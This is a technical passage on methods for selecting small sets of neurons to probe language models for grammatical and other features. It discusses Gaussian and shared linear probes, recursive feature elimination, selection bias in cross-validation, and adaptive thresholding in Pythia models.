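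The first few fastText dimensions were more informative than BERT's first few neurons. With two dimensions, fastText reached an average normalized mutual information of 0.306, about twice BERT's score. The gap had shrunk to 0.053 by 50 dimensions. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues estimated that encoding an attribute takes roughly 10 dimensions in fastText and 35 in BERT. The pattern held for most attributes and languages, but BERT was ahead in the Indic languages with two neurons, and on animacy, gender and number with 50.

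They conclude that fastText concentrates grammatical information in fewer dimensions than BERT does. The difference between 10 dimensions and 35 is large in absolute terms, but a fastText vector is less than half as long as a BERT vector, so the proportions are closer, at 3.3 percent for fastText and 4.6 percent for BERT. The scores are also lower bounds on the information present, and the bound may be tighter for one system than for the other. If fastText's dimensions are closer to Gaussian, the probe will capture a larger share of the information they contain.

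The figure of 35 is where an average curve flattens, and the true number could be higher or lower. It would be lower if a smaller set does equally well, since a greedy search can miss such a set, and higher if later neurons carry information that the probe fails to extract. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that the full vector gave little or no improvement in accuracy over 50 dimensions, but their probe may also have failed to extract information, because a Gaussian probe on all 768 neurons has 296,064 parameters per label and is likely to overfit.

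### Falling scores and missed neurons

Adding a neuron to a set can never reduce the information the set contains about the label, but it can reduce the probe's estimate of that information. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues plotted normalized mutual information for grammatical case in five randomly chosen languages and saw the estimates start to decline after a certain number of neurons. In their main results, they therefore report the highest score that any subset of each set reached, so the curves can't go down even if the probe's estimates do. The search continued to 50 neurons even when the validation log-likelihood fell, because a noisy neuron can lower the log-likelihood and still raise accuracy.

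Part of the decline comes from overfitting. A Gaussian over 50 neurons has 50 means and 1,275 variances and covariances for each label. For grammatical gender in Irish, the probe must estimate those 1,325 numbers for the feminine label from 327 training words. Errors in the covariances make the probe subtract noise that isn't there, so it makes wrong predictions with high confidence.

Fauvel and colleagues observed the same problem in their images. With 50 training pixels per class and fewer than about 15 bands, the Gaussian classifier was the most accurate of three. With more bands, support vector machines trained on the same bands did better. The extra bands were evidently still usable, and the Gaussian classifier caused the problem.

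The other cause is that activations need not be Gaussian. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues chose the Gaussian because it requires the fewest assumptions among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, but they acknowledge that it is unlikely to be the true distribution. Outliers are particularly harmful. In the toy layer, a past-tense verb with an activation of −6 on neuron 1 would get a probability of about 0.000006 of being in the past tense. The surprise on this word is 17 bits, which cancels a gain of 0.1 bits on each of 170 other words. A logistic probe can learn a smaller coefficient to limit such losses, since its training maximizes the probability of the correct labels. The Gaussian's parameters are averages of activations, so prediction errors don't affect them.

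The probe can do worse than one that ignores the neurons. Stańczak and colleagues report negative mutual-information scores for it, although true mutual information is never negative. Antverg and Belinkov describe tasks on which its accuracy fell as they added neurons, sometimes below the accuracy of always guessing the most common value.

A poor fit also affects which neurons the search selects. Imagine a neuron whose activation is either −1 or 1 on past-tense verbs, equally often. On present-tense verbs it is 0 three quarters of the time and otherwise −2 or 2, again equally often. This neuron identifies the tense perfectly. But its mean is 0 and its variance is 1 on both tenses, so the two fitted Gaussians are identical and the neuron appears worthless. (A linear probe would miss it too, because the means are equal.)

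Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found a pair of fastText dimensions that together are informative about whether a Portuguese word is singular or plural. The points for each label do not form a Gaussian cloud, and the Gaussian probe did not favour the pair. They found it only when they modelled the activations with a mixture of a Gaussian and a Cauchy distribution, which allows for many more extreme values. Antverg and Belinkov note that choosing neurons by performance has this weakness in general. If the probe can't use a neuron, adding it is unlikely to improve the score, so the search doesn't select it. This weakness may be one reason why the Gaussian ranking had little in common with other methods' rankings in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*.

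### A linear probe trained on random sets

Stańczak and colleagues set out to keep the speed without the Gaussian assumption. They train one linear probe on many random sets of neurons, so that the same coefficients give reasonable predictions whichever neurons are present. Formally, the set $C$ is a latent variable, meaning one that the data don't reveal, and the probe averages over all its possible values:

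$$p_\theta(y \mid a) = \sum_{C \subseteq D} p_\theta(y \mid a, C)\; p(C)$$

Here $p(C)$ gives every set the same weight, and $\theta$ is a single list of coefficients that all the sets share. For a given $C$, the probe adds up only the contributions of the neurons in $C$.

A layer of 768 neurons has about $10^{231}$ subsets, so nobody can compute this sum. Training instead maximizes a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

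$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( \mathbb{E}_{C \sim q_\phi}\left[\log p_\theta\left(y^{(n)}, C \mid a^{(n)}\right)\right] + H(q_\phi) \right)$$

Training samples sets of neurons from the distribution $q_\phi$. In the simpler of two versions, called Poisson sampling, neuron $j$ enters the set with probability $\phi_j$, independently of the others. The expectation is an average over the sampled sets, and it is high when the probe predicts well from them. The entropy $H(q_\phi)$ is higher when the sets vary more, which keeps training from settling on a few of them. Each training step draws a set, predicts the labels from its neurons alone, and adjusts $\theta$ and $\phi$ to increase the bound. The procedure resembles dropout, which randomly switches off units while a network trains.

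The coefficients stay fixed after training. The greedy search evaluates each candidate set by including only that set's neurons in the sum, which takes even less computation than evaluating a Gaussian density.

The drawback is that each neuron has the same coefficient in every set, even when different sets need different values. In the toy layer, neuron 1 needs a coefficient of 2 when it is read alone and 5.6 when it is read with neuron 3. The shared coefficient will probably fall between these values and be wrong for both sets. The Gaussian probe does not have this problem, but it relies on an assumption about the distribution of the activations that the linear probe does not need.

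To measure the effect of sharing one probe, Stańczak and colleagues compared the shared probe with a benchmark probe retrained for every set, using 100 random sets of neurons of each size. The scores below are mutual-information estimates, so higher is better.

| Neurons in the random set | Shared probe | Retrained probe | Shared as a share of retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 40% |
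| 50 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 58% |
| 500 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 97% |

The shared probe almost matches the retrained one on sets of 500 but recovers less than half as much information from sets of ten. The way sets are sampled during training may explain this. The entropy is greatest when every $\phi_j$ is one half, and sets drawn with those probabilities contain about 384 neurons, give or take 14. If $\phi$ stays near that point, training almost never uses a set of ten, and the coefficients are fitted to work alongside hundreds of others. Small sets matter most in a search for a sparse probe, so this loss is a real drawback of the shared probe, even though it cuts the computation from hours to minutes.

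Because the sets were random, these scores measure only how much sharing coefficients between sets lowers performance, not how good the greedy choices are. Greedy selection depends on how the probe ranks candidates, so a probe that underestimated every set's score by the same factor would still select the same neurons as a retrained one. But the underestimate probably varies between sets. A neuron like neuron 3, which is useful only for cancelling the noise in another, needs a precise coefficient that depends on its partner, so a compromise coefficient could hide much of its value. Researchers can at least remove the underestimate from the final score by training an ordinary probe on the selected neurons, which adds one fit for each set size they report.

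Later studies have used the method to compare languages. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) uses it to find the neurons that carry grammatical information in each language as a model trains. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022), Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues used the Poisson version to select 50 neurons for each of 14 grammatical categories in up to 43 languages. They also kept all forms of each verb or noun in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so that a probe could not score well by memorizing words, as it could with the standard division used in the 36-language survey.

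On average, two languages shared about ten of their top 50 neurons for a category. Two random sets of 50 from a layer of 768 would share about three. The overlap varied widely between categories. In the largest of the three models, it was statistically significant in 74 percent of language pairs for grammatical number, but in only 5 percent for mood.

The search selected neurons by log-likelihood on the test data, so it may have picked up some chance patterns. This is less serious for the study's main results, which concern which neurons were selected, than it would be for a report of how well those neurons predict. Chance patterns would tend to make the sets for two languages less alike. Redundancy could have the same effect. Fauvel and colleagues found that repeated searches often switched between neighbouring spectral bands that carried nearly the same information, and that two versions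 of cross-validation agreed on only 35 percent of the selected bands on average. Wavelengths make it easy to see that bands at 776 and 780 nanometres are close substitutes. Neurons have no such order to help identify near-copies, so two languages that appear to use different neurons may share a group of near-copies from which the search happened to pick different members.

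## Recursive feature elimination in gene-expression data

Pruning with retraining starts with every input and removes them in stages, the reverse of forward selection. Its best-known form, recursive feature elimination, comes from cancer research. Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002) developed it in *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines* to tell types of tissue apart using the activity of a handful of genes, chosen from thousands measured in a few dozen patients. The adaptive thresholding that Gurnee and colleagues use on neurons repeats the same pruning and retraining but removes more inputs at a time.

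### The loop

The classifier was a linear support vector machine. Like a logistic probe, it computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and it predicts one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. Training places the boundary so that the gap to the nearest examples on either side is as wide as possible. The loop has four steps:

1. Train the classifier on the inputs that remain.
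2. Compute the squared weight $w_i^2$ of each input.
3. Remove the input with the smallest squared weight.
4. Return to step 1 unless the required number of inputs is left.

If the loop runs until no inputs remain, reversing the order of removal ranks all the inputs. An input near the top of this ranking does not necessarily predict well alone, because it was kept as part of a set.

Guyon and colleagues use a small example to show why the retraining in step 1 matters. A classifier's five inputs are two copies of a variable $x_1$ and three copies of an equally useful variable $x_2$. Training splits each variable's weight evenly among its copies, so each copy of $x_1$ gets 1/4 and each copy of $x_2$ gets 1/6. Keeping the two inputs with the largest weights from this single fit would keep both copies of $x_1$ and lose $x_2$. The loop instead removes one copy of $x_2$ and retrains, after which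 all four remaining inputs have a weight of 1/4. If it next removes another copy of $x_2$, the last copy has a weight of 1/2 after retraining, so the loop then removes a copy of $x_1$ and ends with one of each.

If the four-way tie in this example had been broken differently, the loop would have kept different copies. Guyon and colleagues saw the same instability in real data, where a slight change in the set of genes often produced a completely different ranking.

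### What a squared weight measures

A small weight suggests that the classifier could do without an input. For a probe fitted by least squares, one can check this exactly. Let $X$ be the matrix with a row for each example and a column for each input, with every column centred on zero, and let $w$ be the fitted weights. Because $w$ is already optimal, changing it by $\delta$ raises the sum of squared errors by $\delta^{\top} X^{\top} X \delta$. Removing input $i$ forces $\delta_i = -w_i$, and refitting sets the other entries of $\delta$ so that the increase is as small as possible. The smallest possible increase is

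$$\Delta E_i = \frac{w_i^2}{\left[(X^{\top}X)^{-1}\right]_{ii}}$$

where the denominator is the $i$-th diagonal entry of the inverse matrix. The reciprocal of that entry is the squared length of $\tilde{x}_i$, the part of input $i$ that no linear combination of the other inputs can reproduce. The cost of a deletion is therefore $w_i^2 \lVert \tilde{x}_i \rVert^2$. If the inputs are uncorrelated and on the same scale, all the remainders are equally long, and the input with the smallest squared weight is also the one that costs least to remove.

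When inputs are correlated, the input with the smallest squared weight may not be the one whose removal raises the error least. Suppose three inputs each have a variance of 1, inputs 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9, and input 3 is unrelated to both. The fitted weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. Ranking by squared weight removes input 3, which raises the average squared error by $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Removing input 1 would raise it by only $0.5^2 \times (1 - 0.9^2) = 0.0475$, because refitting would increase input 2's weight to 0.95 and recover most of input 1's contribution.

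Guyon and colleagues justify ranking inputs by squared weight with an older approximation from neural-network pruning, which holds the other weights fixed when one is set to zero. This overstates the harm of removing an input that has a good substitute. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, used the full matrix of second derivatives to prune networks and report that removing the smallest weights often removes the wrong ones.

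Scale can also distort the ranking, since an input with smaller values needs a larger weight to have the same effect. Guyon and colleagues therefore subtracted each gene's mean and divided by its standard deviation, and they say this preprocessing had a strong effect on the results.

The exact formula didn't help with their data, which had more genes than patients. In that case $X^{\top}X$ has no inverse, and removing one gene usually doesn't raise the training error at all. A support vector machine still gives a ranking, because it picks the boundary with the smallest $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i^2$ among all those that separate the classes, and $\frac{1}{2}w_i^2$ is input $i$'s share of that sum. Probes on language models usually have more examples than neurons, so the formula works for a least-squares probe. It also holds approximately for a logistic probe without a penalty if the second-derivative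 matrix of the probe's loss replaces $X^{\top}X$. The result is then about twice the drop in log-likelihood, as long as the drop is small.

### How many classifiers each method trains

Full backward elimination doesn't rely on weights, but trains a classifier for every possible deletion at every step. Going from 1,024 inputs to 8 takes

$$\sum_{s=9}^{1024} s = 524{,}764$$

fits. Removing the input with the smallest weight takes one fit at each size from 1,024 to 8, or 1,017 in all.

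| Going from 1,024 candidate inputs to a set of 8 | Fits |
|---|---|
| Backward elimination, testing every deletion | 524,764 |
| Forward selection, testing every addition | 8,164 |
| Pruning by weight, one input at a time | 1,017 |
| Pruning by weight, half the inputs at a time | 8 |

At one second per fit, testing every deletion would take six days and pruning one input at a time would take 17 minutes. Counting fits also understates how much more computation backward elimination needs than forward selection, because the forward search never trains a classifier on more than 8 inputs, whereas the backward search trains on an average of about 680.

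Least squares is an exception because one fit and one matrix inversion give the exact increase in training error from each possible deletion. True backward elimination therefore needs no more fits than pruning by weight. Refitting the probe for each candidate deletion is necessary only if the probe has no such formula or if the experimenter wants to judge each deletion on held-out data.

Pruning by weight was already practical in 2002, when Guyon and colleagues ranked 2,000 genes in about 15 minutes and 7,129 genes in three hours on a Pentium processor. They found that removing one gene at a time gave better sets than removing many at once, but the difference was significant only for sets of fewer than about 100 genes. They suggested removing genes in large groups at first, then one at a time once a few hundred remain.

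### Leukemia and colon cancer

The first dataset had measurements of 7,129 genes from patients with one of two types of leukemia. The 38 training samples came from different sources than the 34 test samples. Guyon and colleagues first cut the genes to 4,096 and then halved the set repeatedly until one gene was left. For comparison, they used a filter that divides the difference between a gene's two class means by the sum of its standard deviations in the two classes. The table gives the accuracy of a support vector machine on the test samples.

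| Genes kept | Recursive elimination | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| 7,129 (all) | 85% | 85% |
| 64 | 94% | 97% |
| 16 | 100% | 94% |
| 8 | 100% | 91% |
| 4 | 91% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 1 | 79% | 79% |

Each test patient accounts for about 3 percentage points, so most of these gaps amount to one to three patients. At its best size the filter made one error and recursive elimination made none, a difference in which Guyon and colleagues reported 84 percent confidence. The choice of genes seemed to matter more than the choice of classifier. A much simpler classifier, in which each gene votes with a weight based on its filter score, also made no errors when it used 64 genes from recursive elimination. The filter and recursive elimination chose quite different genes, with at most a quarter in common in sets of 16 or fewer.

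The colon dataset recorded the expression of 2,000 genes in 40 tumours and 22 normal tissues. Guyon and colleagues first trained on half of the 62 samples and tested on the other half. Recursive elimination made 3 errors with 8 genes, while the filter, with its own voting classifier, made 6 with 16 genes. Both methods ranked a smooth-muscle gene first. Normal colon samples contain more muscle than tumours do, so the classifiers were partly detecting the mix of cells in each sample rather than cancer.

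Guyon and colleagues then trained on all 62 samples, removed genes one at a time, and measured accuracy by leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains the classifier on all samples but one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for every sample. Recursive elimination reached 100 percent accuracy with as few as 7 genes, and the filter reached 90 percent. The first smooth-muscle gene now ranked 41st, compared with 5th for the filter. The choice of classifier mattered, because the same loop with a least-squares classifier ranked a smooth-muscle gene first. They think the support vector machine avoided this ranking because its boundary depends only on the hardest samples, some of which were tumours rich in muscle.

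### Selection bias

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, showed that the leave-one-out results were much too good. The cross-validation left each sample out only when it trained the final classifier, after the sample had already helped to choose the genes. With 2,000 genes and 62 samples, some small set of genes will fit almost any labelling by chance, so genes chosen using the test sample's label can predict that label even if the classifier is trained without it.

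To measure the bias, Ambroise and McLachlan repeated recursive elimination on 50 random divisions of the colon data into 31 training and 31 test samples, using only the training samples to choose genes. The average test error was lowest with 26 genes, at 17.5 percent. On the leukemia data, the error was about 5 percent. When they ran the method on all 62 colon samples, they estimated that the uncorrected leave-one-out error was 10 to 15 percentage points too low.

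They also shuffled the labels of the colon samples at random, so that no gene could have any real relation to the labels, and repeated the whole analysis 20 times. An unbiased error estimate should then be near chance. The corrected estimates were between 40 and 45 percent, but the uncorrected leave-one-out error was close to zero for sets of 128 genes and only about 10 percent for sets of eight.

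Guyon and colleagues avoided this mistake by using separate test sets, but their best results were probably still somewhat lucky, because they reported the set size that did best on the test samples. A single small test set also gives an imprecise estimate of the error rate. A classifier with a true error of 5 percent would get all 34 leukemia patients right about one time in six. On the colon data, they made 3 errors in 31, or 10 percent. This is well below the average that Ambroise and McLachlan found over 50 divisions of the data, though differences in preprocessing may explain some of the gap.

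The correction also changes what pruning appears to achieve. In the corrected estimates, the error stayed about the same until around 64 genes were left, then rose sharply. Pruning therefore made the classifier much smaller without reducing its accuracy, but it gave little or no improvement over using all the genes.

Forward selection has the same problem. Ambroise and McLachlan ran it on the colon data with a different linear classifier, after filtering the candidates down to 400 genes. The uncorrected error was 6.5 percent with three genes, while the corrected error was about 15 percent once the set had more than seven. Recursive elimination did 2 or 3 percentage points better than forward selection on both datasets.

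### Selecting inside each fold

The remedy is to treat selection as part of training. In ten-fold cross-validation, the experimenter divides the data into ten parts, then leaves out each part in turn, runs the entire selection procedure from scratch on the other nine, and tests the resulting classifier on the part left out. The average of the ten error rates is the estimate of the classifier's error. Ambroise and McLachlan found that this estimate had little bias on either dataset. They prefer ten parts to leaving out one sample at a time, which gives a nearly unbiased estimate that varies a lot from one dataset to another.

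Nesting the selection like this takes about ten times as much training, plus one more run on all the data to get the final set. Pruning 1,024 inputs to 8 one at a time would take 11,187 fits instead of 1,017. The ten runs will usually choose different inputs. With thousands of genes, Ambroise and McLachlan expect a run to share at most a few with the final set. The nested estimate therefore measures how well the procedure works on data of this kind, not how well one particular list of genes works.

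A nested estimate can still be too high if the experimenter uses it to choose the size of the set. In *Less Biased Measurement of Feature Selection Benefits*, Reunanen ran forward selection on a radar dataset with 34 inputs. The true gain in accuracy from using the best set instead of all the inputs was about 2 percentage points, but the scores from the search overstated it by 12 points. An outer loop of cross-validation reduced the overstatement to 3 points, but some remained because the highest of many averages is usually high partly by luck. The bias almost disappeared when Reunanen chose the set size for each fold from the other folds' scores, then took the fold's own score at that size.

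### More search can mean more overfitting

Guyon and colleagues tried to improve on recursive elimination by testing combinations of the genes it had selected for leukemia. They easily found a pair with no leave-one-out errors and a wide gap between the classes. A classifier using this pair misclassified 13 of the 34 test patients, only one fewer than always predicting the more common type of leukemia would have.

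Reunanen (2003), in *Overfitting in Making Comparisons Between Variable Selection Methods*, argues that this is a general problem for studies that compare search methods. A search guided by cross-validation scores can overfit them, particularly if it is computationally intensive, so the scores can't reliably show which of two methods is better. Some published claims that more exhaustive searches beat simpler ones did not hold up when Reunanen re-examined them using independent test data. Recursive elimination's ten-point lead over the filter on the colon data is open to the same objection, because the elimination loop has more ways than the filter to fit the samples by chance.

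The effect depends heavily on the amount of data. In *A Pitfall in Determining the Optimal Feature Subset Size*, Reunanen (2004) ran forward selection on a standard test problem with 40 inputs, using a classifier that gives each example the label of its nearest neighbour. In one run with 1,000 examples, 12 inputs were best by the search scores, raising accuracy from about 74 percent to over 79 percent. On 4,000 new examples, those 12 inputs were 2.4 percentage points less accurate than all 40. Over repeated runs, the apparent gain averaged 22 points with about 60 examples and 5 points with 1,000, but the average true change was never more than about 3 points.

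### Keeping test data out of a neuron search

Anyone who selects neurons for a probe has to set the test data aside before the first step that uses labels. That step may be a quick filter that cuts a layer to a shortlist, even if a more careful search follows, or it may be the choice of layer, number of neurons or penalty size. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010) extends the warning to any choice made by optimizing a score on a finite sample. A researcher who tries eight values of $k$ in each of 32 layers and reports the best of the 256 test scores has used the test data for selection, even if every neuron was chosen on training data.

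Probing datasets are usually large enough to split once into training, selection and test data, without nested folds. Chance also affects selection less than it does in gene data. With 100 selection examples, the best of 768 useless neurons would be right on about 65 percent of them, but with 10,000 it would be right on less than 52 percent. A large dataset may still contain few examples of a rare feature. The grammatical survey by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, for example, had 327 feminine Irish words. Nested folds are worth the extra training in such cases.

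Shuffling the labels is a useful check on the whole procedure, as it was for the colon data and for the monkey recordings of Backen and colleagues. The researcher shuffles the labels across all the data, then repeats every step, including the filter, the pruning and the choice of $k$. If test accuracy is clearly better than chance over several shuffles, information about the test labels has leaked into the selection.

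## Adaptive thresholding in the Pythia language models

Gurnee and colleagues looked for over 100 features in seven Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features include the programming language of a file, a token's part of speech and the occupation of a person named in the text. Each feature needs a separate search in every layer, and the models have 146 layers in total, so the study required more than 14,600 searches. Adaptive thresholding makes this many searches practical by running recursive feature elimination in a few large steps.

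### The procedure

For one feature in one layer, the method works as follows:

1. Compute each neuron's average activation on positive and on negative examples, and keep the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference.
2. Fit a logistic probe with an elastic-net penalty to these neurons.
3. Keep the $k_t$ neurons with the largest coefficients in absolute value, where $k_t$ is the next size on the schedule.
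4. Fit a new probe to the neurons that remain.
5. Return to step 3 until the schedule ends.

An elastic net penalizes both the absolute values of the coefficients and their squares. Training minimizes

$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N} c^{(n)} \log p\left(y^{(n)} \mid a^{(n)}\right) + \lambda_1 \sum_j |w_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j w_j^2$$

The $\lambda_1$ term pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, and the $\lambda_2$ term spreads weight across correlated neurons. The factor $c^{(n)}$ balances the classes, so if 11 percent of passages are French, each French passage counts about as much as eight non-French ones. Gurnee and colleagues tuned their settings on a small sample of features and models, then used them everywhere.

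Halving the set from 1,024 neurons to 1 takes 11 fits, one at each size, or about 160,000 fits for 14,600 searches. Across all the searches, removing one neuron at a time would take 15 million fits, and full forward selection of 256 neurons from the 1,024 candidates would take more than 3 billion.

One run also yields a probe for every size on the schedule. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recommend adaptive thresholding for comparing many values of $k$. They prefer the mean-difference filter when speed matters most, and an exact solver when a guarantee is needed and there is enough compute to run it.

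Halving is only one possible schedule. Gurnee and colleagues ran their main sweep from 256 neurons down to 1, but their paper does not list the sizes in between. According to the README of the study's code repository, wesg52's *sparse-probing*, the job scripts contain the settings for each run, and the core of the method needs little more than scikit-learn, a standard Python library. Anyone who reimplements the method from the paper alone has to choose a schedule, and the choice can change which neurons remain.

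### Duplicate neurons and the size of a step

The gene example with copied inputs showed why pruning needs retraining. A small regression example shows how much accuracy can depend on that retraining. The target is $y = 0.8z + 0.5n$, where $z$ and $n$ are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Neurons 1 and 2 both equal $z$, and neuron 3 equals $n$. The target's variance is $0.64 + 0.25 = 0.89$.

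A probe that reads all three neurons predicts $y$ perfectly if the coefficients of the two copies add up to 0.8 and neuron 3's coefficient is 0.5. A light penalty on the squared coefficients splits the 0.8 equally, so each copy gets 0.4. Pruning to one neuron in a single step therefore keeps neuron 3, which has the largest coefficient but explains only $0.25/0.89$ of the variance, an $R^2$ of 0.28. Pruning one neuron at a time first removes one of the copies. Refitting raises the other copy's coefficient to 0.8, so the next step removes neuron 3 and leaves the remaining copy, which has an $R^2$ of 0.72.

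When two neurons are nearly identical, noise determines which one the search keeps. Real neurons are never exactly identical, so one will get a slightly larger coefficient, but a different sample of training text could easily reverse the order. The search would then select a different neuron, with almost no change in the final accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a search for the sparsest probe can miss important neurons that are redundant in the probing data. They suggest iterative pruning to find them all, which presumably means removing the neurons already found and searching again.

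Retraining can help only if at least one copy remains after the cut. Suppose the target is $0.8z + 0.3(n_1 + n_2 + n_3 + n_4)$, with all five variables independent and standardized, so that its variance is 1. The layer has eight neurons, of which four are copies of $z$ and the other four each carry one $n_i$. The first fit gives each copy a weight of 0.2 and each of the other neurons a weight of 0.3. Halving the set removes the four neurons with the smallest weights, which are all the copies of $z$, so no later refit can recover $z$.

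Pruning one neuron at a time first removes one copy, which raises the other three to 0.27. It then removes a second copy, which raises the last two to 0.4, above the 0.3 of the other neurons. The table gives the $R^2$ of a probe retrained on each set. "Ranked once" means keeping the top neurons from the first fit.

| Neurons kept | Ranked once | Halving | One at a time | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
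| 5 | 1.00 | not visited | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In this example, halving does no better than a single ranking, even though it retrains the probe after every cut. Pruning one neuron at a time does much better at small sizes, but the last two neurons it keeps are both copies of $z$, so one is redundant. It keeps both because each copy's coefficient of 0.4 is larger than the 0.3 of a neuron that would have added new information. With five neurons, the single ranking is better, since its top five are the four $n_i$ neurons and one copy. Ranking deletions by the exact increase in error would avoid this redundancy, because removing a spare copy barely increases the error.

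Guyon and colleagues advised removing genes in large groups first and one at a time later. For neurons, this schedule protects the final pruning steps but not the early ones. Duplicate neurons are most at risk of removal early on, when the weight is split among the largest number of them.

It is hard to say how many near-copies of neurons a language model contains. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) grouped all 9,984 neurons in BERT's 13 layers by how strongly their activations correlate. They kept one random neuron per group and trained classifiers on the kept neurons for a range of language tasks. They could drop 85 percent of the neurons without lowering average accuracy.

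The grouping threshold behind the 85 percent figure allowed neurons to share a group with an average absolute correlation of only about 0.3, so the figure does not mean that 85 percent of the neurons are duplicates. The remaining 1,500 neurons may have been enough for the tasks. With a stricter threshold, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.7, about 95 percent of the groups lay within one layer or adjacent layers, so substitutes for a neuron are likely to be in the same layer or close by.

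### Ranking once and retraining on longer lists

An older method ranks the neurons only once. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) fitted one elastic-net probe to the 2,000 neurons of a translation model to predict each word's part of speech. They chose the elastic net because penalizing only the absolute values of the weights tends to select one neuron from a correlated group, and they expected some properties to depend on groups of neurons.

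Part of speech has many labels, and the probe has a separate list of coefficients for each. For every label, the algorithm selects the neurons with the largest coefficients that together make up a small percentage of that label's total weight. It adds these neurons to the ranking, then repeatedly raises the percentage and adds any new ones until it has ranked every neuron.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the ranking in two ways. In the masking test, they set all but the selected neurons to zero and kept the original coefficients. In the retraining test, they fitted a new probe to the same neurons. The table shows percent accuracy on English parts of speech. The probe on all 2,000 neurons reached 93.5%.

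| Neurons kept | Top, masked | Top, retrained | Bottom, masked | Bottom, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.8 | 89.1 | 15.8 | 80.6 |
| 15% | 78.3 | 90.5 | 17.9 | 84.8 |
| 20% | 84.1 | 91.2 | 21.5 | 87.2 |

Retraining the probe on the same top 10 percent of neurons adds 19 points, so most of the loss under masking comes from coefficients that were fitted to the full set and don't suit the smaller one. Retraining helps even more at the bottom of the ranking. The 200 neurons with the least weight look almost useless in the masking test, but a new probe trained on them scores 80.6 percent. A neuron often has a small coefficient in the full probe only because other neurons supply the same information.

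A simple baseline that gives every word its most frequent tag is right 91.6 percent of the time, slightly more than the retrained probe on the top 20 percent. Much of what these probes read may therefore be the identity of the word.

Retraining after a single ranking corrects the coefficients but can't bring back a neuron that was ranked too low. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) reduced this problem in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* by letting the set grow. They ranked all of a model's neurons once and retrained a probe on the top-ranked ones, adding about 1 percent of the model's neurons at a time until accuracy came within a chosen tolerance of the full probe's.

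In the three-neuron example, this procedure would first try neuron 3 alone, then add one of the copies and stop with a perfect fit. The single ranking fails there only if the researcher limits the probe to one neuron.

The next table gives the number of neurons Durrani and colleagues needed with a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points and, after the slash, 2 points. ELMo is an older recurrent language model, T-ELMo is its transformer version, and XLNet is a transformer of BERT's size. Chunking divides a sentence into phrases, and supertagging gives each word a detailed label for its role in the syntax.

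| Task | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 / 250 | 400 / 250 | 430 / 215 | 368 / 153 |
| Semantic tagging | 400 / 250 | 400 / 400 | 716 / 286 | 307 / 307 |
| Chunking | 1,000 / 600 | 1,000 / 600 | 860 / 430 | 983 / 614 |
| Supertagging | 1,500 / 698 | 1,500 / 734 | 2,365 / 716 | 1,014 / 675 |
| All neurons | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |

Syntax takes more neurons than parts of speech in every model, but the exact numbers depend heavily on the error tolerance. For supertagging in T-ELMo, accepting another 1.5 points of error cuts the set of neurons by 70 percent. The sets are also large compared with a single neuron for French because each set has to distinguish every label in its task at once.

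The ranking depends on the penalty as well. Durrani and colleagues searched over values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ and scored each pair by

$$S = 0.5\,(A_{\text{top}} - A_{\text{bottom}}) - 0.5\,(A_{\text{unpenalized}} - A_{\text{penalized}})$$

The first bracket is the gap in accuracy between the top and bottom 20 percent of neurons under masking. The second is the accuracy the full probe loses because of the penalty. The search favours penalties that sharply separate the top of the ranking from the bottom, so the masking results partly reflect this tuning.

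Experiments by Durrani and colleagues also support the argument that small probes are less able to learn a task on their own. As a control, they gave each distinct word a random label, which a probe can predict only by memorizing words. On BERT, the full probe reached about 82 percent on the random labels and the probe with 400 neurons reached 64 percent, so even 400 neurons leave room for a lot of memorization. On real parts of speech, the two probes were almost equal, at 96.0 and 95.9 percent.

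*How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi, 2021) applied the same procedure to BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, a BERT variant. About 5 percent of the neurons were enough for part-of-speech and semantic tagging, and 10 percent for chunking. But the lowest-ranked 5 percent did nearly as well on part-of-speech tagging. In BERT, the top neurons reached 96.0 percent and the bottom ones 94.9. In XLNet, the figures were 96.5 and 91.2.

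With 500 neurons, almost any choice works in BERT, so ranking the neurons again after each cut could add very little. The choice matters more in a model where fewer neurons carry the information. After further training on a question-answering task, XLNet's top neurons still reached 94.7 percent, while its bottom neurons fell to 10.3 percent. Re-ranking should matter most at the sizes Gurnee and colleagues care about, where a probe reads only a few neurons and one that duplicates another takes up a large share of them.

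### What the sweeps over k found

Gurnee and colleagues took the highest test F1 score across layers for each feature, model and value of $k$ in their main sweep, then averaged over related features. Larger models represented programming languages and facts about people more sparsely, meaning that a few neurons predicted these features better than in smaller models. For parts of speech and two-word phrases, model size made surprisingly little difference. For some of the simplest properties of the text, the smallest models had the sparsest representations.

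Gurnee and colleagues suggest that increasing model size has two opposing effects. A larger model can learn rarer features and give some of them their own neurons, but it can also split a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A probe for capitals would then need several neurons in the large model.

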